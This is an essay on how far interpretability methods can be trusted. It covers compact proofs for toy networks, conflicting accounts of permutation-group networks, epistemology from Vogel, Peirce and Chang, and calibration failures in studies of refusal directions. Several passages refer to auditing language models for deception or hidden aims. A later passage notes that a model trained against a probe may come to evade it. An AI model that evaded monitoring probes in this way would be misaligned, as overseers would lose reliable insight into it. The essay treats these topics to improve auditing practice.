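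However, the theorem is about accuracy and doesn't state that the head attends to larger numbers and copies them. A tight bound is a good argument for that interpretation, because a proof built on a badly wrong one would probably have failed. Researchers can be certain of the theorem, but their inference from it to the mechanism is not deductive and could be wrong.

### Two accounts of the same networks

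Research on networks that combine permutations shows what such a proof can add. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and proposed an algorithm based on matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

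tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

They had substantial evidence. Scores of this form explained 84.8% of the variation in their main network's outputs, and removing the rest of the variation did not harm performance. Removing the product of the two main matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the separate traces of ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

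Stander and colleagues used this setup for permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts permutations into cosets, sets such as "all the permutations that put item 5 first". A typical neuron adds two numbers, one determined by the left permutation's coset and the other by the right's. In one such neuron, for example, the numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts item 5 first. With five items, twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each item and position, identify the answer.

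They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the simple case of even and odd permutations. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account equally well. For example, a network that only counted how many cosets the right answer shares with each candidate would also produce outputs that correlate with the matrix scores.

Stander and colleagues then tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers that a neuron receives left accuracy at 100%, as they predicted, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. They also changed the step that sets negative totals to zero so that it made them positive instead. This lowered the networks' already tiny loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

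Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't worked out how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. The coset account left much of the choice of weights open and omitted the network's bias terms.

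The missing part was a small set of vectors that each matrix only rearranges. For permutations of five items, the most common set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25. This also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The rarer kind needs a set of ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

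Wu and colleagues turned their account into a proof. They build an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculate its lead, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other. They then calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, and count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. If the lead is 8 and the difference is at most 5, the real network must be right. If the difference could be as large as 10, the input doesn't count, even if the network gets it right. The idealised network treats all pairs of permutations alike, so running it once is enough to find its lead on all 14,400 pairs.

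They applied the same approach to the coset account and compared the results on 100 networks trained on permutations of five items.

| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average bound was 50.4% because the proof gave a bound near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without a known departure, the average bound was 91.7%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers identified the departures after seeing which proofs had failed, but the departures are visible in the weights, and one kind was associated with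 higher loss.

The 0% bound is weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks. Turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for this one may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an account, but don't treat a poor bound as strong evidence against it.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and the results went in the same direction. This is more damaging to the earlier tests because it means that passing them was weak evidence for the coset account, even though failing them could have refuted it.

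*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses this case to argue for shared auditing standards, since both conflicting papers had passed peer review. Among other things, it proposes a system that traces each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. It attributes the conflict to inconsistent methods, but both teams studied the same kind of network and used ablations. The conflict arose at least as much because each team mistook a correct description of single neurons for a complete account of the algorithm.

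### How far proofs reach

These proofs cover tiny networks with so few inputs that researchers can check them all anyway. In larger networks, the main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in one layer. When they approximated each of four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in practice.

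*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tackles another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. The paper outlines a general way to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary to rebuild the activations of many layers. The error at layer l satisfies

ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + new error at layer l

Here K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double a difference and added a new error of 0.01, the bound would be 0.01 after one layer, 0.31 after five and 10.23 after ten. The paper reports useful bounds for single multilayer perceptron layers in a model with 33 million parameters, but none for a whole model.

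Part of the new error comes from dictionary items that interact inside a neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest item accounts for about 30% of the total input to a neuron on average. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 80% and increased reconstruction error by 20%. This makes the network easier to reason about, but the remaining errors are too large for a proof about the full model.

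Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit behaves like the full network, whereas the usual tests compare the two only on a sample of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every input within a certain distance of the sample. They can also prove that the circuit keeps working when values in the rest of the network are replaced with any others in a given range, which addresses part of the dispute over how to ablate. They tested this on image classifiers that are standard in verification research.

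Such a proof removes doubts about untested inputs, but one of their own examples shows that it doesn't settle which mechanism a network uses. A toy network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ by itself, so it is a perfect circuit. Two other components compute x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", and combining them also gives x₂. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, and each stops working if any part is removed, so the mechanism is still non-identifiable.

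### The problem of easy knowledge

If a chain of reasons can end in a method that people trust without proof of its reliability, the method may seem able to supply that proof itself. Jonathan Vogel described this problem in 2000 with a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

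Something has clearly gone wrong, since she never looked in the tank. But if the gauge is reliable, a simple reliabilist has to say she was justified in each belief about the tank. She can see what the gauge reads, and inferring reliability from a long record of success is normally a good way to reason.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory that allows people to gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Such theories seem to make it far too easy to establish the source's reliability. But without that allowance, people must know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, and it is hard to see how they could ever start.

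A researcher could make Roxanne's mistake with an interpretability method. Suppose that whenever a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" is active, she concludes that the model was being deceptive. She goes through 100 transcripts in which the feature was active, counts each as a correct detection, and reports a success rate of 100%. She would have reported the same rate if someone had shuffled the labels beforehand.

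The method would have received a perfect score whether or not it was reliable, so the score is not evidence of reliability. Published checks are seldom this crude, but some cannot detect particular errors for the same reason, as when researchers use patching both to find a circuit and to score it.

Compact proofs avoid this problem. The program must return a correct lower bound even if the interpretation it receives is false, so an interpretation can't get a high score just because it includes the claim that the network is accurate. The coset account got a bound of 0%, which shows that an account can do badly on the test even if its inventors believed it.

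### The experimenters' regress

Researchers can try to escape Roxanne's position by checking an instrument against something else, but for a new phenomenon there may be nothing to check it against. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenters' regress. His main example, in *Changing Order* (1985), was a dispute over gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber reported around 1970 that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, but other teams built detectors and found nothing. Physicists could not tell which detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves strong enough to detect, and they could not know that without a detector that worked. Collins argued that experiments and calibration alone could not settle the dispute, and that social processes among scientists did.

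Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in 1994 that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. They had calibrated the detectors by sending artificial pulses of energy into the bars, and Weber's method of analysing the data was worse at finding these pulses than his critics' method. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, so some critics also analysed their own data with his method and still found nothing. Weber had also reported matching signals from his detector and another laboratory's, but he had mixed up the time zones and compared recordings made more than four hours apart.

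Collins answered that the argument from calibration assumes the artificial pulses resemble gravitational waves in the ways that matter. The same doubt applies to planted circuits and implanted behaviours, which may not resemble what ordinary training produces.

Franklin's account suggests how researchers can make progress anyway. In addition to using calibration, the physicists changed the analysis to address Weber's objection and found mistakes that didn't depend on whether the waves existed. Wu and colleagues made a similar check when they repeated the coset interventions, which exposed a weakness in the test without assuming that their own account was right. Such checks give researchers reasons to prefer one side before anyone has a perfect detector, though they don't guarantee that this side is right.

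### Justification without proof of reliability

Franklin's physicists still had to trust their eyes and their clocks. James Pryor defended this kind of trust in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000). He argued that when someone seems to see her hands, she is justified in believing she has hands, unless she has a reason to doubt it. She doesn't first need a reason to believe she isn't dreaming. If she later gets good evidence that she is dreaming, that evidence is a defeater, a reason that removes her justification.

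This is a form of modest foundationalism, and it gives researchers a plausible place to start. They can believe what they read on the screen without first proving that their eyesight is reliable. But Pryor's argument concerns perception, so it doesn't extend automatically to the output of an interpretability method. A researcher who sees that an item labeled "deception" is active still has to infer that the model is being deceptive, and that inference depends on the label, the autoencoder and the data. Pryor's view also faces Cohen's problem, because it lets people rely on perception before they have evidence that perception is reliable. Its defenders can reply that people may be entitled to use a source but not to treat it as evidence of its own reliability.

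Reliabilism offers a way to justify the further step from output to interpretation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) applies it to methods that explain a model after training. Critics object that such explanations only approximate what the model does and that nobody can see whether they are right. Oh replies that the demand to see whether they are right comes from internalism, the view that people must be able to grasp and state their reasons for a belief. Externalists, including reliabilists, hold that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

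Oh draws on Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, which looks for three kinds of evidence that a computer method is reliable:

- how well people designed, built and maintained the algorithm
- whether it implements accepted scientific theories and whether experts have assessed its results
- whether scientific communities have come to accept it

This avoids an objection to simpler forms of reliabilism. BonJour imagined a man with a reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. Most people feel that he isn't justified in holding the beliefs it gives him, however often they are true. A scientist who follows Durán does have evidence that her method is reliable. But she also needs reasons to trust that evidence, so the regress returns in a milder form. Acceptance by a community is the weakest of the three. Many researchers accepted saliency maps that turned out to look nearly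 the same when the network's weights were random.

Oh's defence is strongest for his intended use, learning about nature from models trained on scientific data. If an explanation suggests that a certain protein matters in a disease, biologists can test the protein in a laboratory. The explanation can be useful even if it describes the model imperfectly, because the evidence that counts comes from the disease. He explicitly leaves out generative models. Someone auditing a language model wants to know about the model itself, so she has no separate laboratory in which to test the explanation. Her evidence that the method is reliable has to come from other models whose workings or aims someone already knows, and from tests on the model she is auditing that the explanation could fail.

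## Trusting a method until a specific doubt arises

Pragmatists avoid the regress by denying that researchers must show a method is reliable before using it. On their view, people start from the beliefs and methods they already trust, and need to justify one only when someone gives them a reason to doubt it.

### Real and feigned doubt

The American philosopher Charles Peirce developed this view against Descartes, who had proposed to doubt everything and keep only what survived. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce replied that nobody can do this, because people can't drop a belief just by deciding to. Someone who claims to have doubted everything will sooner or later take back all the beliefs he gave up in name only. People do come to doubt things they once believed, but then they have a positive reason to doubt them.

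In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce argued that inquiry needs "a real and living doubt", and that turning a statement into a question doesn't create one. He also thought a proof only has to start from premises that nobody actually doubts, not from premises that nobody could doubt.

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people improving their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never reach a dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. The comparison doesn't explain how the sailors know which plank is rotten.

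J. L. Austin's *Other Minds* (1946) gives part of an answer. Suppose someone reports a goldfinch in the garden, and a listener asks whether it is real. Austin argued that this question needs a special basis, meaning some particular way in which the bird might not be real. For example, it might be stuffed, which people know how to check. A philosopher who asks whether a table is real, without suggesting what could be wrong with it, is like a conjurer who asks an audience member to confirm that a hat is ordinary. In both cases, the person being asked has no idea what to look for.

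"Is this a real feature?" can be a question of the same kind. Austin observed that scientists tend to replace "real" with a narrower term, such as "denatured". Interpretability researchers can likewise ask questions they know how to test, such as whether an untrained network also has the feature, whether the model's output depends on it, or whether it reappears with a new random seed.

Isaac Levi argued in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) that people have to justify changes in their beliefs but not the beliefs they already hold. Adding a belief and giving one up are both changes, so a researcher needs a reason to start relying on natural language autoencoders and a reason to stop relying on patching. Levi recognised two main reasons for giving up a belief. The belief may conflict with the results of a method she trusts, or a rival theory may be promising enough that she should consider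 it without assuming from the start that it is false.

Michael Williams calls his version of this view the default and challenge model. According to the German article *Unterwegs zu einer Erkenntnistheorie nach dem Skeptizismus* (2003), he holds that beliefs are justified by default as long as nobody in fact doubts them, and need explicit justification only once someone raises a relevant doubt. Janvid (2010) explains that a belief with default status isn't certain and can lose that status.

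Williams also distinguishes two meanings of "justified". A person is justified if she has been careful and critical enough, while her belief is adequately grounded if it rests on something that indicates the truth. A researcher who relied on guided backpropagation before anyone had tested it on networks with random weights may have been justified in the first sense, but her conclusions about what the network had learned were poorly grounded.

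The main complaint about this model is that it lets people assume whatever they like. Cíntora and Ornelas (2013), in *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another*, call Williams's default entitlements a euphemism for arbitrary stipulations. Williams can reply that a stipulation stays in force whatever happens, while a default lapses when someone produces a good reason against it. The difference is real, but it doesn't explain why people should start from one default and not another. One laboratory could trust sparse autoencoder feature labels by default while another distrusted them, and the model alone would give no reason to prefer either default.

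A defender could add that every test takes something for granted. Cintora (2011) cites Wittgenstein's observation that people may test what they are told about Napoleon, but don't test whether every record of his life was faked. This shows that some defaults are unavoidable, but not that any particular default is good.

### How thermometers corrected their own standards

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people can start from a poor default and improve on it. Before thermometers, people judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, had no reliable scale, so they showed only whether something was hotter or colder than before. People had reason to trust them because they mostly agreed with sensation, with the reading changing in one direction near a fire and in the other in snow.

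Once people trusted thermoscopes, they could use them to correct their sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the bowl. People believed the thermoscope over their sensations, although they had first trusted it because it agreed with them.

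Investigators needed fixed points, such as the temperature of boiling water, to put numbers on the thermometer's scale. They then used thermometers to show that this temperature varies with air pressure and even with the vessel. So they corrected the standard they had used to mark the scale, for example by specifying the pressure and measuring the steam instead of the water.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers filled with different substances. He had no independent way to measure the true temperature, so he checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so some of them had to be wrong. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, which didn't prove they were right but was a good reason to prefer them.

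Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people rely on an earlier standard and can then use what they learn to correct it. He gives his own glasses as an example. Without them, he can't see the fine scratches on the lenses, but he can if he puts them on and looks in a mirror.

Interpretability has begun to show the same pattern. Researchers scored automated methods against the hand-found indirect-object circuit and later found, using related methods, that the circuit was a poor standard for judging individual edges. They can also copy Regnault by rerunning a method with new seeds. However, the early thermometer makers had many judgements they never had to give up, such as that fire is hotter than snow, and these kept their instruments measuring temperature. Interpretability researchers have many such judgements about what a model does but few about how it does it. Successive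 corrections could therefore make a method more consistent while it still measured the wrong thing.

### Where the default comes from

Pryor also grants default trust, but he thinks it comes from perception itself, not from anything people have already found out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes related views, on which people have a right to some beliefs from perception, memory or testimony even without evidence for them.

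For a pragmatist, default trust comes from a belief's place in an inquiry already under way, so it can extend to instruments. Trust in thermometers had to be acquired, but a chemist today may read one without first defending it. Activation patching could gain that status among interpretability researchers, while a method published last month would still need defending. What people may take for granted also depends on what they are investigating, so a researcher can take patching for granted when studying what an attention head does, but not when studying patching itself.

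Either kind of default could seem to make knowledge too easy, as in the case of Roxanne and her fuel gauge. A pragmatist can reply, like Pryor's defenders, that a source's own readings don't count as evidence of its reliability. Wright (2012) notes in *Replies Part IV* that philosophers once widely assumed that a valid deduction always passes the justification for its premises on to its conclusion, but that many now reject this.

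### Rebutting and undercutting a result

Researchers who trust a method until a specific doubt arises need to know what counts as such a doubt. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the belief, which may still be true. Suppose a wall looks red. If the person who painted it says it is white, that rebuts the belief that it is red. If someone points out that a red lamp is shining on the wall, that undercuts the belief, because a white wall would look the same.

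The hypothetical researcher concluded from her probe's 95% accuracy that the model represents harmfulness at the middle layer. The table shows how different discoveries would affect her claim.

| What she learns | Effect on her claim | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| On many prompts matched for phrasing, even flexible probes can't tell harmful from harmless | Rebuts it | Evidence that the matched prompts had bad labels |
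| A classifier that only counts words is right 94% of the time | Undercuts it | Success on prompts where the words don't give away the answer |
| Any probe could be wrong for some unknown reason | None | There is nothing in particular to test |

Some made-up probabilities show the difference. Suppose she starts with a 0.5 probability that the model represents harmfulness there. She thinks a result as good as 95% has a 0.9 chance of occurring if it does and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't:

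P(represented | 95%) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Then she learns that phrasing alone would give such a result 90% of the time, even if the model didn't represent harm. The 0.1 becomes 0.9, and the probability of her claim returns to 0.5. This undercutting defeater removes the probe's support for her claim without giving evidence against it. Now suppose that the probes fail on matched prompts, which is nine times as likely if the model doesn't represent harmfulness there. The probability then falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

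Some doubts involve a specific alternative explanation that has no evidence behind it. Joshi and colleagues point out that activations could predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. A researcher doesn't have to abandon a finding because of this suggestion alone, but she now has something specific to test, and she would be careless to ignore it if the test is easy.

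### Six faulty measurements

Interpretability methods usually fail without an error message. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six failures found while studying how language models decide to refuse requests. Each produced a plausible but misleading number. For each failure, the paper describes a warning sign in the results and the conditions under which other researchers should look for it.

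The first concerned whether the direction for refusal lies among the directions for moral content. The test takes the refusal direction, set to length 1, and measures the length of the part that lies inside a three-dimensional space built from the moral directions. This score is 1 if the direction lies entirely inside the space and 0 if it lies entirely outside. A low score would seem to show that refusal is separate from moral content.

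As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions one at a time and measured how far each lay inside the space built from the others. These directions should have scored high, but in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at a token just before the model's reply, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. In the baseline, 5% of random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations scored above 0.557. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a known moral direction from a random one, and a low score for refusal would have shown nothing.

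The reason was that activations at this token vary in few dimensions. The paper estimates their number with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction of variation. The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. At this token the ratio was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at the tokens of the request itself. A random direction in d equally important dimensions typically scores about √(3/d) on the test, which is 0.27 for d = 40 and 0.45 for d = 14.7.

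The known moral directions therefore scored about as high as a typical random direction. Reblitz-Richardson describes them as falling below the random ones, which is slightly too strong, because 0.557 is the cutoff for the top 5% of random scores, not their average. Under either description, the test is useless at that token.

| Misleading result | Warning sign | When to look for it |
|---|---|---|
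| Refusal seems to lie outside the moral directions | Known moral directions score no better than random ones | Activations at the token vary in few dimensions |
| One outlier dimension seems to spoil every measurement on Llama | Its 32% share of the variance came from other tokens | A few dimensions have huge activations |
| Directions seem no more related to a space than random ones are | The random baseline is near its maximum (0.92 on Qwen) | One dimension holds much of the variance (59% on Qwen) |
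| The model's components seem to add far too much to the refusal direction | Shares that should total 1 total 3.05 | The model rescales each block's output before adding it |
| Reasoning seems to push GPT-OSS-20B towards refusal but never away from it | The confidence interval has zero width | The model already refuses nearly all of one group of prompts |
| Llama seems to lock in a refusal in a way that OLMo doesn't | The intervention works at earlier layers but not at the one measured | The models settle their answers at different layers |

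The total of 3.05 had passed an earlier check, which required only that the shares add up to at least 0.90. That check could detect missing contributions but not inflated ones. Correcting for the rescaling brought the total to 0.9999, and the new check also has an upper limit of 1.10.

In the GPT-OSS experiment, adding incriminating reasoning made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests, while adding exonerating reasoning did not make it comply with any of the 7 harmful ones. But with only seven harmful requests, the true compliance rate could be as high as about 43%. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a graded series of exonerating texts, the strongest made the model comply with 6 out of 10 harmful requests. The difference between Llama and OLMo also came from which layer the researcher had measured. Llama's score for one-way locking was +0.82 at layer 16 but −0.28 at layer 12, where the model's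 answer was not yet settled.

The second row shows that a doubt can be specific and still mistaken. Llama did have an outlier, so it was reasonable to worry that it had distorted the measurements of refusal, but a check at the token where they were taken found no distortion. The conditions in the last column are likewise reasons to check a result, not to reject it. GPT-OSS also had few dimensions at the token before its reply, but the test still worked there, with the known moral directions scoring 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48.

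Another control is relevant to the invented researcher's next step, pushing activations along her probe's direction. In Reblitz-Richardson's version of the reversed-reply test, a push along the harmfulness direction changed 23% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B. In a later run that added random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction changed no replies, while the random directions changed many. This undercuts the 23% figure as evidence that the model uses the harmfulness direction. It doesn't refute the original study, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which also compared the harmfulness direction with a refusal direction. But it is a good reason for anyone who relies on such tests to include a random direction of the same length.

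All six failures come from one research programme, and nobody outside it has replicated the work. Each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the list contains only failures that someone caught, so it gives no estimate of how many the checks missed. The mathematical point about rescaling should hold for any model built that way, but the other warnings are better treated as good suggestions about where to look.

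### Is a bad record a reason for doubt?

Interpretability has produced many convincing findings that turned out to be wrong. In a forum post from a 2023 research programme, Léo Dana argued that it is therefore fair to distrust the field's tools, citing saliency maps, methods that edit facts in language models, and misleading directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. If most of a field's methods have misled people, a critic could say that we should distrust a new one from the start.

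The critic is right that this failure rate is a positive reason for doubt, of the kind Peirce asked for. Someone who learns that a third of similar findings failed should be less confident in the next one, even if she can't say what might be wrong with it. A pragmatist who insisted on finding a specific fault before lowering her confidence would be ignoring evidence.

But the record can't justify distrusting every method at once. Researchers discovered these illusions by relying on other tests, such as comparisons with random networks, and the discoveries count against the methods only if those tests were sound. Distrusting every method would also mean ignoring details in the record, such as that probes tend to fail when classes differ in phrasing and that scores for written descriptions can be high even for random networks.

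It makes sense to trust methods to different degrees. Peirce noted in an 1873 manuscript that doubt comes in degrees. Someone who suspects that an insurance company may not pay will still buy a policy from it, but only at a lower price. Dana makes a similar point about robustness, which varies with how many arguments support a hypothesis.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose five tiers of evidence for a method, which they call TRUST:

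1. The underlying model predicts well, and the method describes it accurately and gives information that is relevant to the task.
2. Independent experts have reviewed the results, preferably without knowing which are genuine and which are negative controls.
3. The results are stable under small changes, and different users understand them in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers.
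5. The method has led to new predictions that later experiments confirmed.

They graded four methods. Iterative random forests find combinations of variables that matter in a large set of decision trees. CD-T traces the contributions of words and attention heads in transformers. SPEX finds groups of words that jointly affect a language model's output. Generative causal testing produces a hypothesis about what a brain region responds to, then tests it by scanning people while presenting them with stories written to activate that region.

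| Tier | Iterative random forests | CD-T | SPEX | Generative causal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate and relevant | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Reviewed by experts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Stable and clear | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Works on varied tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. New predictions confirmed | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

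These grades are judgements rather than measurements, and Yu co-authored the work on all four methods. Only CD-T explains the inner workings of a neural network. The highest grades in tier 5 also rest on discoveries outside the model. In a study of heart disease, for example, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes or gene combinations that random forests had suggested. This is impressive evidence about the disease, but the random forests could have suggested the right genes even if the method had described their workings imperfectly.

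Generative causal testing also reached the fifth and top tier with only partial grades in the other four, so the tiers are better treated as separate grades than as stages a method must complete in order. For an audit of a language model, strong evidence in the fifth tier would have to be new predictions about the model itself. Auditors might predict from a feature's description that the model will cheat on a kind of task nobody has tried yet.

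### Larger models and higher stakes

A method with a good record on GPT-2 Small may still fail on a model thousands of times larger, even if nobody yet has a specific reason to expect it to. A pragmatist would be wrong to trust it there by default, because its record covers only its use on certain networks for certain questions. Some known problems also vary with scale. Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest.

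Knowing why a method failed helps researchers decide which differences between models matter. The inflated total in OLMo came from where the model rescales its activations, so whether another model has the problem should depend on where it rescales them, not on its size. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which a conclusion should transfer to new settings, which lets others check those conditions. Researchers can also run positive controls on the large model itself. Dana suggests making a new tool robust on simple circuits while also extending it to complex ones, then combining the two lines of work.

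Waiting for a specific doubt seems reckless when missing a hidden aim could cause a disaster. Dana appeals to the "security mindset", the habit of assuming that something can always go wrong, perhaps because of a condition nobody thought to test.

Part of the answer is already in *Other Minds*, where Austin says that precautions need only be reasonable for current purposes. Greater danger makes more precautions reasonable. Suppose p is the chance that a result is wrong, L is the loss if people act on the error, and c is the cost of a further check that would reliably catch it. The check is worth making if

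p × L > c

If the loss from an error is ten times the burden of checking for it, the check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. If the loss is 100,000 times the burden, the check is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.001%. The same probe could therefore be good enough to send suspicious requests to a human reviewer but not to declare a powerful model safe.

When the stakes are high enough, even a slight and general doubt can justify more checking, as the security mindset recommends. But an auditor can't choose a check just from knowing that a method might be wrong. She still has to decide whether to spend the next week on a random baseline, a new set of prompts or a second model with a planted aim, and specific doubts are her best guide.

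A good record is also weaker evidence if something selects for cases where the tool fails. For example, if developers train a model to avoid setting off a probe, training may favour activations that the probe misses. The probe's past success on other models is then little evidence that it is reliable on this one. But training against the probe is itself a specific reason to doubt it, so a pragmatist can accept this point without changing her view.

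### Doubts that nobody looks for

The most serious objection is that people might have no doubts because they have avoided finding any. Peirce recalled a friend begging him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. He called this way of keeping one's beliefs the method of tenacity, and expected it to fail because people meet others who think differently and start to wonder who is right. Such doubts are less likely to arise in a small field whose members use the same tools, read the same papers and get more credit for discoveries than for reporting failed checks.

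Peirce expected more from a community than agreement. He wrote in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* that if disciplined and candid people examine a theory and refuse to accept it, its author should doubt it too. *Genuine Doubt and the Community* emphasises that his ideal community has no fixed limits and needs a method objective and inclusive enough to settle its beliefs. A few laboratories checking one another's work fall well short of that ideal.

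Reblitz-Richardson reports an example from the same research programme. An earlier paper had claimed that a model's late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as its early ones. A later control showed that most of the difference came from larger activations in the late layers, and the ratio fell to about 2. The people working on the project had read the result many times without noticing the problem. An auditor without the context of the earlier work found it when rereading the result after publication. Reblitz-Richardson admits that the programme's written checks didn't catch the error.

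Williams's requirement that people be careful and critical provides the best reply. On that reading, a method keeps its default status only while its users make a reasonable effort to find its faults. How much the absence of known faults should reassure them depends on how hard they have looked. If a method has a 30% chance of a serious fault, and a search would find such a fault with probability s, then the chance that a fault remains after an unsuccessful search is

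P(fault | none found) = 0.3 × (1 − s) / (0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7)

If no one searches for faults, s is 0 and the chance of one stays at 30%. If a search that would find 80% of such faults finds none, the chance falls to about 8%. Researchers can raise s by running positive and negative controls routinely, inviting critics who use other methods, and publishing the tests that failed.
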